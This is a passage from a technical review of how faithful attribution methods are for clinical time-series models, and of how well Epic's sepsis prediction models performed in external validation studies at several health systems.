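R(i←j) = [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ ] × Rⱼ

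The activity of neuron i is aᵢ, the strength of its connection to neuron j is wᵢⱼ, and Rⱼ is the relevance to be divided. Explaining a prediction takes only one backward pass, so the system could do it in real time.

For its middle layers, xAI-EWS used a variant that counts only positive connections, to keep the explanations simple. If three neurons contribute +3, +1 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, the basic rule gives them 3, 1 and −2. The positive-only rule gives them 1.5, 0.5 and 0. As a result, xAI-EWS could show what had raised a patient's risk but not what had lowered it. At the input layer it used another rule, which divides the relevance in proportion to the squared connection strengths, regardless of the patient's values.

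The display showed a timeline of the ten most relevant measurements. Each reading was a dot, larger if it was more relevant, blue if its value was unusually low and red if it was unusually high. For one patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76.2%, the most relevant measurements were a fast breathing rate, a fast pulse and a low level of the blood protein albumin. The breathing and pulse dots grew towards the time of the prediction although the readings did not seem to rise, which suggests that the model gave more weight to recent hours, a pattern that a list of current values would not have shown.

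Showing ten rows is one way to make 792 cells readable. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single cells are the wrong unit to score, because their scores lack coherence over time and can't carry over from one patient to the next. Its method learns a dictionary of recurring patterns from the model's internal activations, each with its own measurements and time span, and then identifies the patterns behind a given prediction.

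Lauritsen and colleagues had emergency doctors judge the quality of the explanations. The doctors could say whether a fast pulse and low albumin made sense as signs of sepsis, but they couldn't tell whether the network had used them.

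## Do attributions show what the model actually relies on?

Researchers have to experiment on a model to find out whether it used the measurements that an explanation highlights. The four main ways of doing this can each give the wrong answer.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

Researchers can test attributions on synthetic data, where they choose which cells (each a single measurement at one time step) carry the signal that determines the outcome. They then train a model on the data and check whether the attributions highlight those cells. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) applied this test to recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. It measured precision, the share of highlighted cells that carried signal, and recall, the share of signal-carrying cells that the method highlighted. In general, the attribution methods failed to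 find the right measurements at the right times. They did better with temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which scores each time step first and then the measurements within it.

Which method scores best depends on the synthetic dataset. On one, Jang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.745 for the masking method ExtremalMask and 0.433 for integrated gradients. On another, ExtremalMask's recall was 0.012. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a combined measure of precision and recall on a third dataset, where integrated gradients scored 0.752 and Dynamask 0.220.

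The deeper problem is that the researcher knows what determined the outcome in the data, which may differ from what the model learned. Suppose lactate determines the outcome, but the pulse always rises with it. A network could learn to use the pulse alone. An attribution that credited only the pulse would then be faithful to the network, but the test would score it as completely wrong.

One way around this is to explain a model simple enough that its true attributions are known. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) checked their Shapley method on a linear forecasting model, for which a formula gives the exact attributions. This is a fairer test, but a method that works on a linear model may not work on a recurrent network.

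### Deleting the top-ranked measurements

Deletion tests can be run on real patient data. They remove the cells with the highest attributions and run the model again. If the prediction changes a lot, the cells mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two measures: comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top cells are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only the top cells remain. The two can conflict when, for example, either of two abnormal results is enough to trigger an alert. Keeping just one of them preserves the score, but so does removing it, so the same result looks both sufficient and unimportant.

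Some researchers measure the drop in accuracy instead of the change in the prediction. Jang and colleagues object that accuracy depends on what happened to the patient as well as on the model. If a model relies on a misleading signal, deleting that signal can make the model more accurate, so an attribution that correctly identified the signal scores worse.

The software also has to replace each deleted value with something. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared several replacements across four datasets and five attribution methods. A replacement could work well for one class of cases and badly for another, and the best choice varied with the dataset and the model. This could happen in intensive care. Replacing a dying patient's lactate of 6 mmol/L with an average value of 1.5 will probably lower the risk score. Replacing a stable patient's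 1.4 with 1.5 will barely change it, even if the model relied heavily on that reading to predict low risk. The test would then rate explanations as faithful for high-risk predictions but not for low-risk ones.

Deletion also produces records unlike any in the training data, so the model's output may change because the records are unfamiliar. *TimeSliver* (2026) avoids this by retraining the model on the selected time points alone. But the retrained model can learn to use information that the original ignored, so its accuracy is better evidence of where information lies in the data than of what triggered the original alert.

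Average scores can hide large differences between cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested 30 series of shop sales and found that deleting inputs in order of attribution made the forecasts worse much faster than deleting them at random. However, the standard deviation of this effect across series was about as large as its average. If patients vary as much, a good average score is weak evidence that the explanation for any one patient is faithful.

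Developers can also design a method to score well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents one that directly optimises its score on deletion and on the reverse procedure, insertion, which restores the top-ranked inputs first. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness for such a method than for one designed without the test in mind.

### Changes that cancel out

Deletion tests usually remove many cells at once, which can hide their individual effects. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of dying. Removing a high lactate lowers this to 0.50, and then removing a reassuring blood pressure raises it back to 0.80. The net change is 0, so if both were removed together, neither would seem to matter. Adding the sizes of the two changes instead gives a cumulative change of 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

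Jang and colleagues built two measures on this idea. Cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, removes cells one after another, starting with the largest attributions regardless of sign, and adds up every movement in the prediction:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here xₖ is the record after k removals, F gives the probability of each outcome, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. With two outcomes, death and survival, any change in one probability changes the other by the same amount, so every change counts twice and the CPD in the example is 1.20. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same sum but removes the cells with the smallest attributions first. A good method has a high CPD and a low CPP, because removing the cells it ranks highest changes the prediction and removing those it ranks lowest does not.

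They also showed that the older tests can easily mislead. They used integrated gradients to explain a model predicting death in the MIMIC-III intensive care data, then masked the top 10% of points. When they ranked the points by the size of their attributions, the model kept 97.4% of its original predictions. When they ranked the same attributions by signed value, so that the deletions all pushed the prediction in the same direction, it kept 85.5%. Changing only the ranking made integrated gradients score better than ExtremalMask, which left 93.0% of predictions unchanged.

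The table compares CPD with comprehensiveness, an older measure, on the same task. ContraLSP is the masking method whose replacements resemble real series with a different outcome. TimeX++ trains a second network to produce the masks.

| Method | CPD after 50 removals | Comprehensiveness after masking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.001 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.204 | 0.234 |
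| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | −0.009 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.127 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. ContraLSP came second of 14 methods on comprehensiveness and last on CPD. On CPD, plain integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, beat every newer method except TIMING.

A mask only has to keep the prediction nearly the same, so it can miss effects that cancel each other out. In the example above, a mask could hide both the lactate and the blood pressure and leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Jang and colleagues' CPP results fit this explanation, because removing the cells that masks had ranked as unimportant still changed the predictions.

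CPD also has a fault, because it can give equally important cells a higher score when they are deleted in a different order. Suppose four cells add +2, +2, −2 and −2 to the total z in a logistic regression, which makes z zero and the risk 0.50. If the software deletes the two positive cells first, the risk moves from 0.50 to 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and back to 0.50, a cumulative change of 0.96. If it alternates positive and negative cells, the risk moves between 0.50 and 0.12 four times, a cumulative change of 1.52. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and say that developers should not exploit it.

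The figures in the table also come from a test that replaced deleted values with zero, which may favour integrated gradients and TIMING because both use zero as their reference input. With average values as the replacement and 10% of the points removed, TIMING scored 0.250, no better than GradientSHAP, another gradient method, so its lead depends on the replacement value. The gradient methods still scored well above the mask methods, with integrated gradients at 0.243, ExtremalMask at 0.154 and ContraLSP at 0.048.

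The effects are small in absolute terms. A CPD of 0.342 over two outcomes is a change of 0.171 in the predicted risk of death, an average of about a third of a percentage point for each of the 50 deletions. An explanation that displays three or four cells would therefore cover only a small part of what affects this model's predictions.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, either all together or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after for the same patient data. For the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. If a method produces almost the same explanation for the trained network and the randomized one, its output can't depend much on what the network learned. A method that highlighted the most abnormal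 readings in every chart would fail this test, even if its output looked sensible to a doctor.

A method can also fail a sanity check for reasons unrelated to the model. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), the original experiments ignored the sign of the attributions. An attribution that went from +0.5 to −0.5 would have counted as unchanged, even though its meaning had reversed. Other researchers found that the same method could pass or fail depending on the task.

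Passing the test is weak evidence too. A method that turned each set of weights into a different meaningless pattern would pass, because the patterns would differ.

### Asking several methods

Explanation methods often give different answers. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered this in their daily work. When it happens, people may be tempted to trust whatever the methods agree on.

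But methods can agree because they share a design. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on medical text and found that top-ranked words overlapped most between methods of the same family. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap averaged 0.31 between SHAP and LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, much as Kernel SHAP does. The overlap between SHAP and an attention-based method averaged 0.19. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns radiotherapy for breast cancer, makes the general point that agreement does not establish whether the inputs influence the prediction, so it adds a separate deletion test.

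Disagreement between methods seems more informative. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a paper on electrocardiograms (ECGs), argues that methods that disagree about the same model cannot all track it equally well. This goes a little too far, because the two explanations of the lactate model in the previous section were both correct and differed only because they compared the patient with different reference inputs. Researchers would have to use the same reference for every method before they could count disagreement as error.

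Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. *Signal or noise?* compared ECG networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks may have learned different ways to reach the same answer, in which case different maps could all be faithful. If a hospital retrains its model, the displayed explanations could therefore change even when the alerts are as accurate as before.

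### Fourteen methods, two patients

Most of these tests cover models that make one prediction per case. Yadav and Subbian studied dynamic prediction, using a model that estimated every five minutes whether an ICU patient in the HiRID data would develop circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. They defined circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L plus either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the heart or blood vessels. The model was a small transformer with 231 input features, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 2.44 million test predictions. Each prediction could use only current and earlier data.

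They then ran 14 methods on it:

- six based on gradients, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP
- four that remove, replace or shuffle values
- FIT and the attention network RETAIN
- the masking methods Dynamask and ExtremalMask

They inspected the resulting maps by eye for two patients, chosen because both had complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. For each patient, they looked closely at two neighbouring time steps, five minutes apart.

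The gradient and replacement methods produced maps that differed sharply between the two steps, although a patient's condition rarely changes that much in five minutes. The gradient methods gave most of the attribution to the current step and almost none to earlier hours, so a developer could not see what the model had responded to before the failure. Methods that removed or shuffled values gave weight to measurements taken after the prediction being explained. Yadav and Subbian also found no clear way to combine the separate maps for successive time steps.

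The methods designed for time series had different problems. A temporal version of integrated gradients assigned nearly all the importance to one or two features. FIT's scores jumped from hour to hour, and RETAIN's became large mainly after the failure had begun. The two masking methods gave smoother maps, with scores that rose as the failure approached, so Yadav and Subbian recommend masks.

A sharp change in a map shows that it is unfaithful only if the model's basis for the prediction stayed the same, and a new lactate result can change that basis in five minutes. Maps that give almost no weight to earlier hours may also be accurate. The model was predicting a condition defined by lactate and blood pressure, so the latest values of both are probably the best guide to the next 12 hours. Deleting the earlier hours and checking whether the prediction changed would have settled whether the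 model used them, but the evaluation was purely visual. The chosen time steps also fell during circulatory failure, but the model was built to predict its onset, so the maps may show how the model behaves outside its intended use.

The leak of future data is a clearer fault. If the model cannot use later measurements, their attributions should be exactly zero. A nonzero value points to an error in the explanation software or a flaw in how the model is blocked from using future data. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, notes that it is often unclear whether the model or the attribution method caused an apparent error. Here a developer could find out by altering a later measurement and checking whether the earlier prediction changes.

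### Masks or gradients?

Yadav and Subbian favour masks, but masks rank low on Jang and colleagues' measures. The two studies used different tasks and criteria. Jang and colleagues explained one prediction of death per patient and measured how far the model's output moved. Yadav and Subbian explained a stream of predictions and judged whether the maps were smooth and well timed. Dynamask's smoothness is partly built in, so a mask can pass a visual check while ranking the cells badly.

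Yadav and Subbian say they are interested in developing and debugging models, and they leave bedside use to later research. Debugging requires faithful explanations, so the deletion evidence should count for more for their purpose. That evidence is still incomplete, because neither paper measured how faithful masks are on dynamic predictions.

A third comparison shows how unstable such rankings are. Yeo and colleagues tested TI-SAE, their method for finding recurring patterns inside a model, on five networks. The networks used 48 hours of intensive care data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay longer than a week. The deletion test removed a growing share of the top-ranked measurements and averaged the change in the prediction. They ran three versions of the test, which replaced each removed value with the patient's nearest reading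 of the same measurement, replaced it with the median patient's value, or left it missing, as if nobody had taken the measurement.

They preferred the patient's nearest reading as the most realistic, and with it TI-SAE came first on four of the five networks. When they deleted entries outright, it came first on two, and with the median value on one. The results for STraTS, the network on which TI-SAE did worst, show how far a single method can move:

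| Method | Nearest own reading | Median patient's value | Entry deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.067 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Dynamask | 0.034 | 0.076 | 0.252 |
| Random ranking | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

Dynamask scored half as high as integrated gradients in the first column and more than twice as high in the last. With the median value, TI-SAE did worse than a random ranking. Dynamask scored low on most of the other networks with the preferred replacement. ExtremalMask and TimeX++ scored close to random, but Yeo and colleagues excluded them from the comparison because they suspected that their own adaptations of the two methods to irregular hospital data were at fault.

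The replacements test different kinds of reliance. Substituting the patient's nearest reading barely changes a lactate value that has been high all day, so it mainly shows whether the model responds to sudden changes. Deleting the entry also removes the fact that somebody ordered the test. If a method does well only when entries are deleted, it may have found measurements whose presence matters more to the model than their values, although the prediction could also change because deletion makes the record unusual. Anyone claiming that a method is faithful therefore needs to state which replacement they used, and a hospital can't assume that the claim holds for a different neural network.

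### What the clinicians rated

A language model wrote a short clinical label, such as "Severe Metabolic Acidosis", for each of TI-SAE's patterns. Yeo and colleagues also asked four clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, to rate 30 of these labels, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians saw each pattern's three main measurements and some example patients, so they were judging whether the label fitted the pattern. Some objected to labels that named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the measurements could not distinguish one type of shock from another.

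Yeo and colleagues separately tested whether the network relied on the patterns. Removing the 26 highest-ranked patterns changed the predicted risk of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for removing 26 patterns in random order. The ranking was therefore informative about the model, but removing random patterns still had more than half the effect.

The same clinicians then compared two written explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote both, one based on TI-SAE and the other on integrated gradients. By majority vote, the clinicians thought the TI-SAE version described clinical concepts better for 39 patients and the other version did so for 4. On faithfulness, they preferred each version for 4 patients and tied on 42, and they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. They were judging whether the text matched the explanation method's output,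 so even a clear preference would not have shown that the output reflected what the network relied on.

Most of TI-SAE's advantage came from the labels. When the researchers removed them, an automated judge preferred TI-SAE for 24 patients and integrated gradients for 23. The language model also received each patient's full table of values, which is enough to write a convincing account of a sick patient without an attribution.

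In a further experiment, Yeo and colleagues removed the parts of TI-SAE that give each pattern a time window and keep it within one organ system. The patterns became much harder to interpret, and a measure of how well they kept to one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. The deletion scores hardly changed, which suggests that these parts make the patterns readable but have little effect on how faithful they are to the model.

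### Why lactate at the top proves little

Clinicians usually want explanations to be plausible, a preference that *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) also describes. Yeo and colleagues scored plausibility by measuring how often the top-ranked cells coincided with readings that count as severe on the SOFA scale of organ failure. On the STraTS network, the most plausible method was WinIT, a relative of FIT that looks at windows of time. WinIT scored 0.032 on the deletion test with the patient's nearest reading, less than half the 0.071 scored by TSR, the two-step procedure.

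Written explanations add another step between the model and the reader. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) tested whether a language model could write explanations of predicted deaths in intensive care that were clinically plausible and somewhat aligned with SHAP's attributions. An explanation could be plausible without matching the attributions. Even close alignment would not show that an explanation was faithful to the prediction model, because SHAP is itself an approximation.

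Checking attributions against the patient's physiology can be circular. *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* examined whether jumps in integrated gradients coincided with changes in the children's vital signs. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the value's distance from the reference, so an attribution will tend to move with the vital sign even if the model's sensitivity to it stays constant. Seeing them move together is some reassurance that the software works correctly, but only weak evidence of what the model relies on.

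Jang and colleagues present lactate as a success for TIMING. The method ranked it as the most important feature in two patients whose deaths the model had predicted correctly, a result they call "consistent with clinical knowledge". But because high lactate is a sign of danger, it would also be at the top of many explanations that had nothing to do with the model, including a simple list of the most abnormal results.

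Medical knowledge is flexible enough to justify other findings too. For patients who survived, Jang and colleagues interpret lower blood pressure as a sign of stability, citing research on treating high blood pressure. But in intensive care, low blood pressure is a standard warning sign, and Yadav and Subbian included it in their definition of circulatory failure. If TIMING had instead shown low blood pressure raising the risk, that would also have looked plausible.

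An attribution display can look plausible and still hide what the model relies on. Suppose one model's risk score is 0.1 × lactate, and another's is 0.4 if anyone has ordered a lactate test and 0 if not. A patient with a measured lactate of 4.0 scores 0.4 on both. If the display combines the result and the order under one name, it will show "lactate: +0.4" for both models, which a doctor will find convincing. But the second model is using a shortcut, because its score depends only on whether staff were worried enough to order the test. A developer can tell the models apart by changing the recorded lactate to 1.0 and leaving the order in place. The first model's score will fall to 0.1, while the second's will stay at 0.4.

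## How have deployed sepsis alerts performed?

In independent tests, the first version of Epic's sepsis model often ranked patients poorly. The second version ranks them much better, but most of its alerts are still wrong. Its results also look worse when researchers score every prediction instead of one per hospital stay.

### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by University of Michigan researchers, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

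At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). About 12% of the flagged stays (843) involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Of the 843 patients whose sepsis it caught, 183 did not receive antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 flagged stays.

A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that Epic's sepsis warnings seemed to appear two or three times a day. He thought they distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

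Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and CDC, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it measured something less useful. A hospital wants warnings about patients whose sepsis its staff haven't yet recognised, and the Michigan test comes closer to measuring how well the tool provides them. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which version 1's AUROC fell to 0.47 when only scores from before treatment were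 counted.

Epic disputed the Michigan results in a statement to Jercich for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could only have raised the share of cases missed above 67%. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

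Epic's better argument was that the model, used in real time, would likely have identified the 183 patients without timely antibiotics, whom staff might otherwise have missed. But staff would have had to pick them out from 6,971 flagged stays.

### A median lead time of zero in Texas

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated version 1 of the model on 145,885 encounters in 2023 at two county emergency departments in Houston. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition and Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The model alerted in 7,183 encounters, or 5%. For sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital encounter, these rose to 41.5% and 31.4%.

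Even 14.7% is a favorable estimate because it excludes 1,703 sepsis patients who triggered an alert, but not in the six hours before onset. If these patients count as missed, the model caught 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%.

An alert fired in 2,253 encounters with sepsis. In half of them it came after sepsis had begun, so the median lead time was zero. For the other half, the paper gives conflicting counts of alerts in the six hours before onset, 1,126 in one passage and 550 in the sensitivity calculation. Even the higher count is only 21% of the sepsis cases.

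Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random. It caught 1.3% of cases, and 0.4% of its alerts were correct, so the Epic model did perform better than chance. But the random alert's specificity was 95.5%, almost identical to the Epic model's 95.3%. Any alert that fires rarely will have a high specificity, so a high specificity is little evidence that an alert is useful.

The Epic alerts were live throughout the study and may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Because the study's definition of sepsis required both orders, an alert could have contributed to a patient being counted as having sepsis. This would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

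### Different hospitals, different results

*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a study of version 1 covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine US hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions, and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill, which is discouraging for intensive care.

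*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), by researchers at the New York hospital system Northwell Health, pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning chance explains almost none of the variation between the results, so 0.65 is not a reliable estimate for any one hospital. The nine-hospital study was one of the three and supplied most of the 922,754 cases, so the pooled figure does not independently confirm that study's result.

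The full review covered 22 studies of several Epic tools at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The best result was 0.79, for the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care and deaths on the ward. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. It pointed out that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site and has been independently validated at four health systems. This is a fair objection to judging version 2 by the 0.65 result.

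Hospitals that still run version 1 of Epic's sepsis model don't benefit from the update. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, on version 2, while more than 100 organisations remained on version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the four-system study that Epic cited, reports these figures.

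### Version 2 at four health systems

When Epic revised the model in 2022, it switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition didn't exist when it developed version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested the resulting model on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had trained the model locally and used it for live alerts. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

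| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC, per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, per prediction, next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
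| Positive predictive value, per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Version 2 was a large improvement over version 1, which had a per-stay AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues moved the evaluation cutoff earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

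A hospital can't rely on another hospital's alert threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

Much of the difference in AUROC probably comes from differences between the patients. The median MetroHealth encounter lasted about five hours and produced 11 predictions, while the median Michigan encounter lasted most of a day and produced 93. Many MetroHealth patients presumably came to the emergency department, were not very ill, and went home. A model can easily rank such patients below those with sepsis.

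The results also exclude some sepsis patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count result yet, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores. This removed patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. They made up 10% of cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Michigan's 60% sensitivity therefore amounts to detecting about 42% of all its sepsis cases, fewer than a hospital might expect from the reported figure, although an alert could have done little for patients who arrived with sepsis.

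The median lead time before sepsis was 7.3 hours at Michigan, 1.9 at Emory and 4.2 at MetroHealth. The paper gives 10.3 hours for OHSU, with the middle half of cases between 1.3 and 81.4. The same three numbers appear in the text as the time from arrival to sepsis, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake. Long lead times can also be misleading because Wong and colleagues measured them from the first time a patient's score crossed the threshold, so a high score on Monday counts as a successful warning of sepsis on Thursday.

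### From 20% correct to 2%

The per-prediction figures in the last row of the table look much worse than the per-stay figures, although both use the same scores and thresholds. For the per-prediction figures, Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis began within four hours after each score above the threshold. They found one case for every 24 to 69 of these high scores.

Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for six hours, and sepsis begins ten hours after it falls below. The model updates every 15 minutes, so it produces 24 high scores. Counting per stay gives one correct alert, but counting per prediction gives 24 wrong ones, because sepsis did not begin within four hours of any of them. All 24 are correct if sepsis can begin at any later point in the stay. Over that longer horizon, the positive predictive value at the four systems rose back to between 13% and 26%.

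The relevant figure depends on what staff do with an alert. If they put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-stay figure is a reasonable guide. If a nurse has to come to the bedside immediately, the four-hour figure is closer to what the nurse will experience, although no sensible hospital would send all 24 alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, most of which came just after admission, but the share that were correct remained low.

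### The Tufts result, step by step

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the comparison on 31,951 emergency and inpatient stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them. They tested version 2 as Epic supplies it, without local training, and treated a score of 25 or more as an alert. They evaluated it in three ways:

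1. **One score per stay.** For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one.
2. **Every hour.** Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The result was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.
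3. **Every hour, with muting.** They repeated the second calculation, but silenced alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53.

The per-stay method overstates the model's performance because researchers can only choose which score to use once they know when sepsis began. If a patient set off five false alarms the day before sepsis began, the calculation leaves out those alarms. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off false alarms, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

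Muting made the result worse because a false alarm can block a later correct one. Suppose sepsis begins at hour 60, so an alert counts as correct if it comes between hours 52 and 60. If the score first reaches 25 at hour 50, the alert is two hours too early and counts as false. The software then stays silent until hour 58, so it can't alert during six of the eight hours when an alert would count as correct.

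Muting changes which alerts reach the staff but not the model's scores, so it doesn't reduce the model to guessing at random. In this example, staff did get a warning ten hours ahead, and a nurse who took it seriously might have helped the patient, but the AUROC doesn't measure that benefit. The result still shows that a hospital should test its muting rule together with the model, since neither AUROC from the unmuted scores would have revealed the problem.

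The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 also needs explaining, because other researchers found much better per-prediction results for version 2. Wong and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 over eight. Both studied locally trained versions, which may account for part of the difference, but the hour-by-hour averaging probably accounts for more. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were also most common early on. If researchers pool all the predictions, giving higher scores at hour 3 than at hour 50 improves the model's measured performance. Tuttle and colleagues removed this effect by comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay.

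Both calculations are valid, but the one at Tufts is harder to inflate. Staff already know that sepsis often appears soon after arrival, but they need help choosing between patients. With a score of 0.62, the model, which had no local training, probably gave them little of that help.

The model also performed particularly poorly in older patients. Patients over 69 accounted for just over half of the sepsis cases, but the per-stay AUROC for this group was only 0.75, and the model raised an alert for about a third of those without sepsis.

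### Mass General Brigham: the definition and the unit

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham and got different results under each definition of sepsis. The positive predictive values below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per stay | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
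| Positive predictive value | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The same scores on the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85, depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition with the highest AUROC identified fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, so its positive predictive value was lower. With Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, at most half of the alerts were correct at any threshold.

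The result depended at least as much on which patients were in the sample. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues looked only at patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. At the best-balanced threshold for that group, the model flagged 36% of patients, and about one flag in five was correct. So a good part of the 0.89 came from separating patients well enough to go home from those who were not, which doctors can do without software.

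The AUROC was also lower for emergency patients who needed immediate care (0.74) than for those whom triage nurses had classed as less urgent (0.95). This fits the per-prediction results, which were lowest in intensive care, at 0.76. Wong and colleagues didn't report intensive care separately, so 0.76 is the most direct evidence of how version 2 performs there, although it comes from a single health system.

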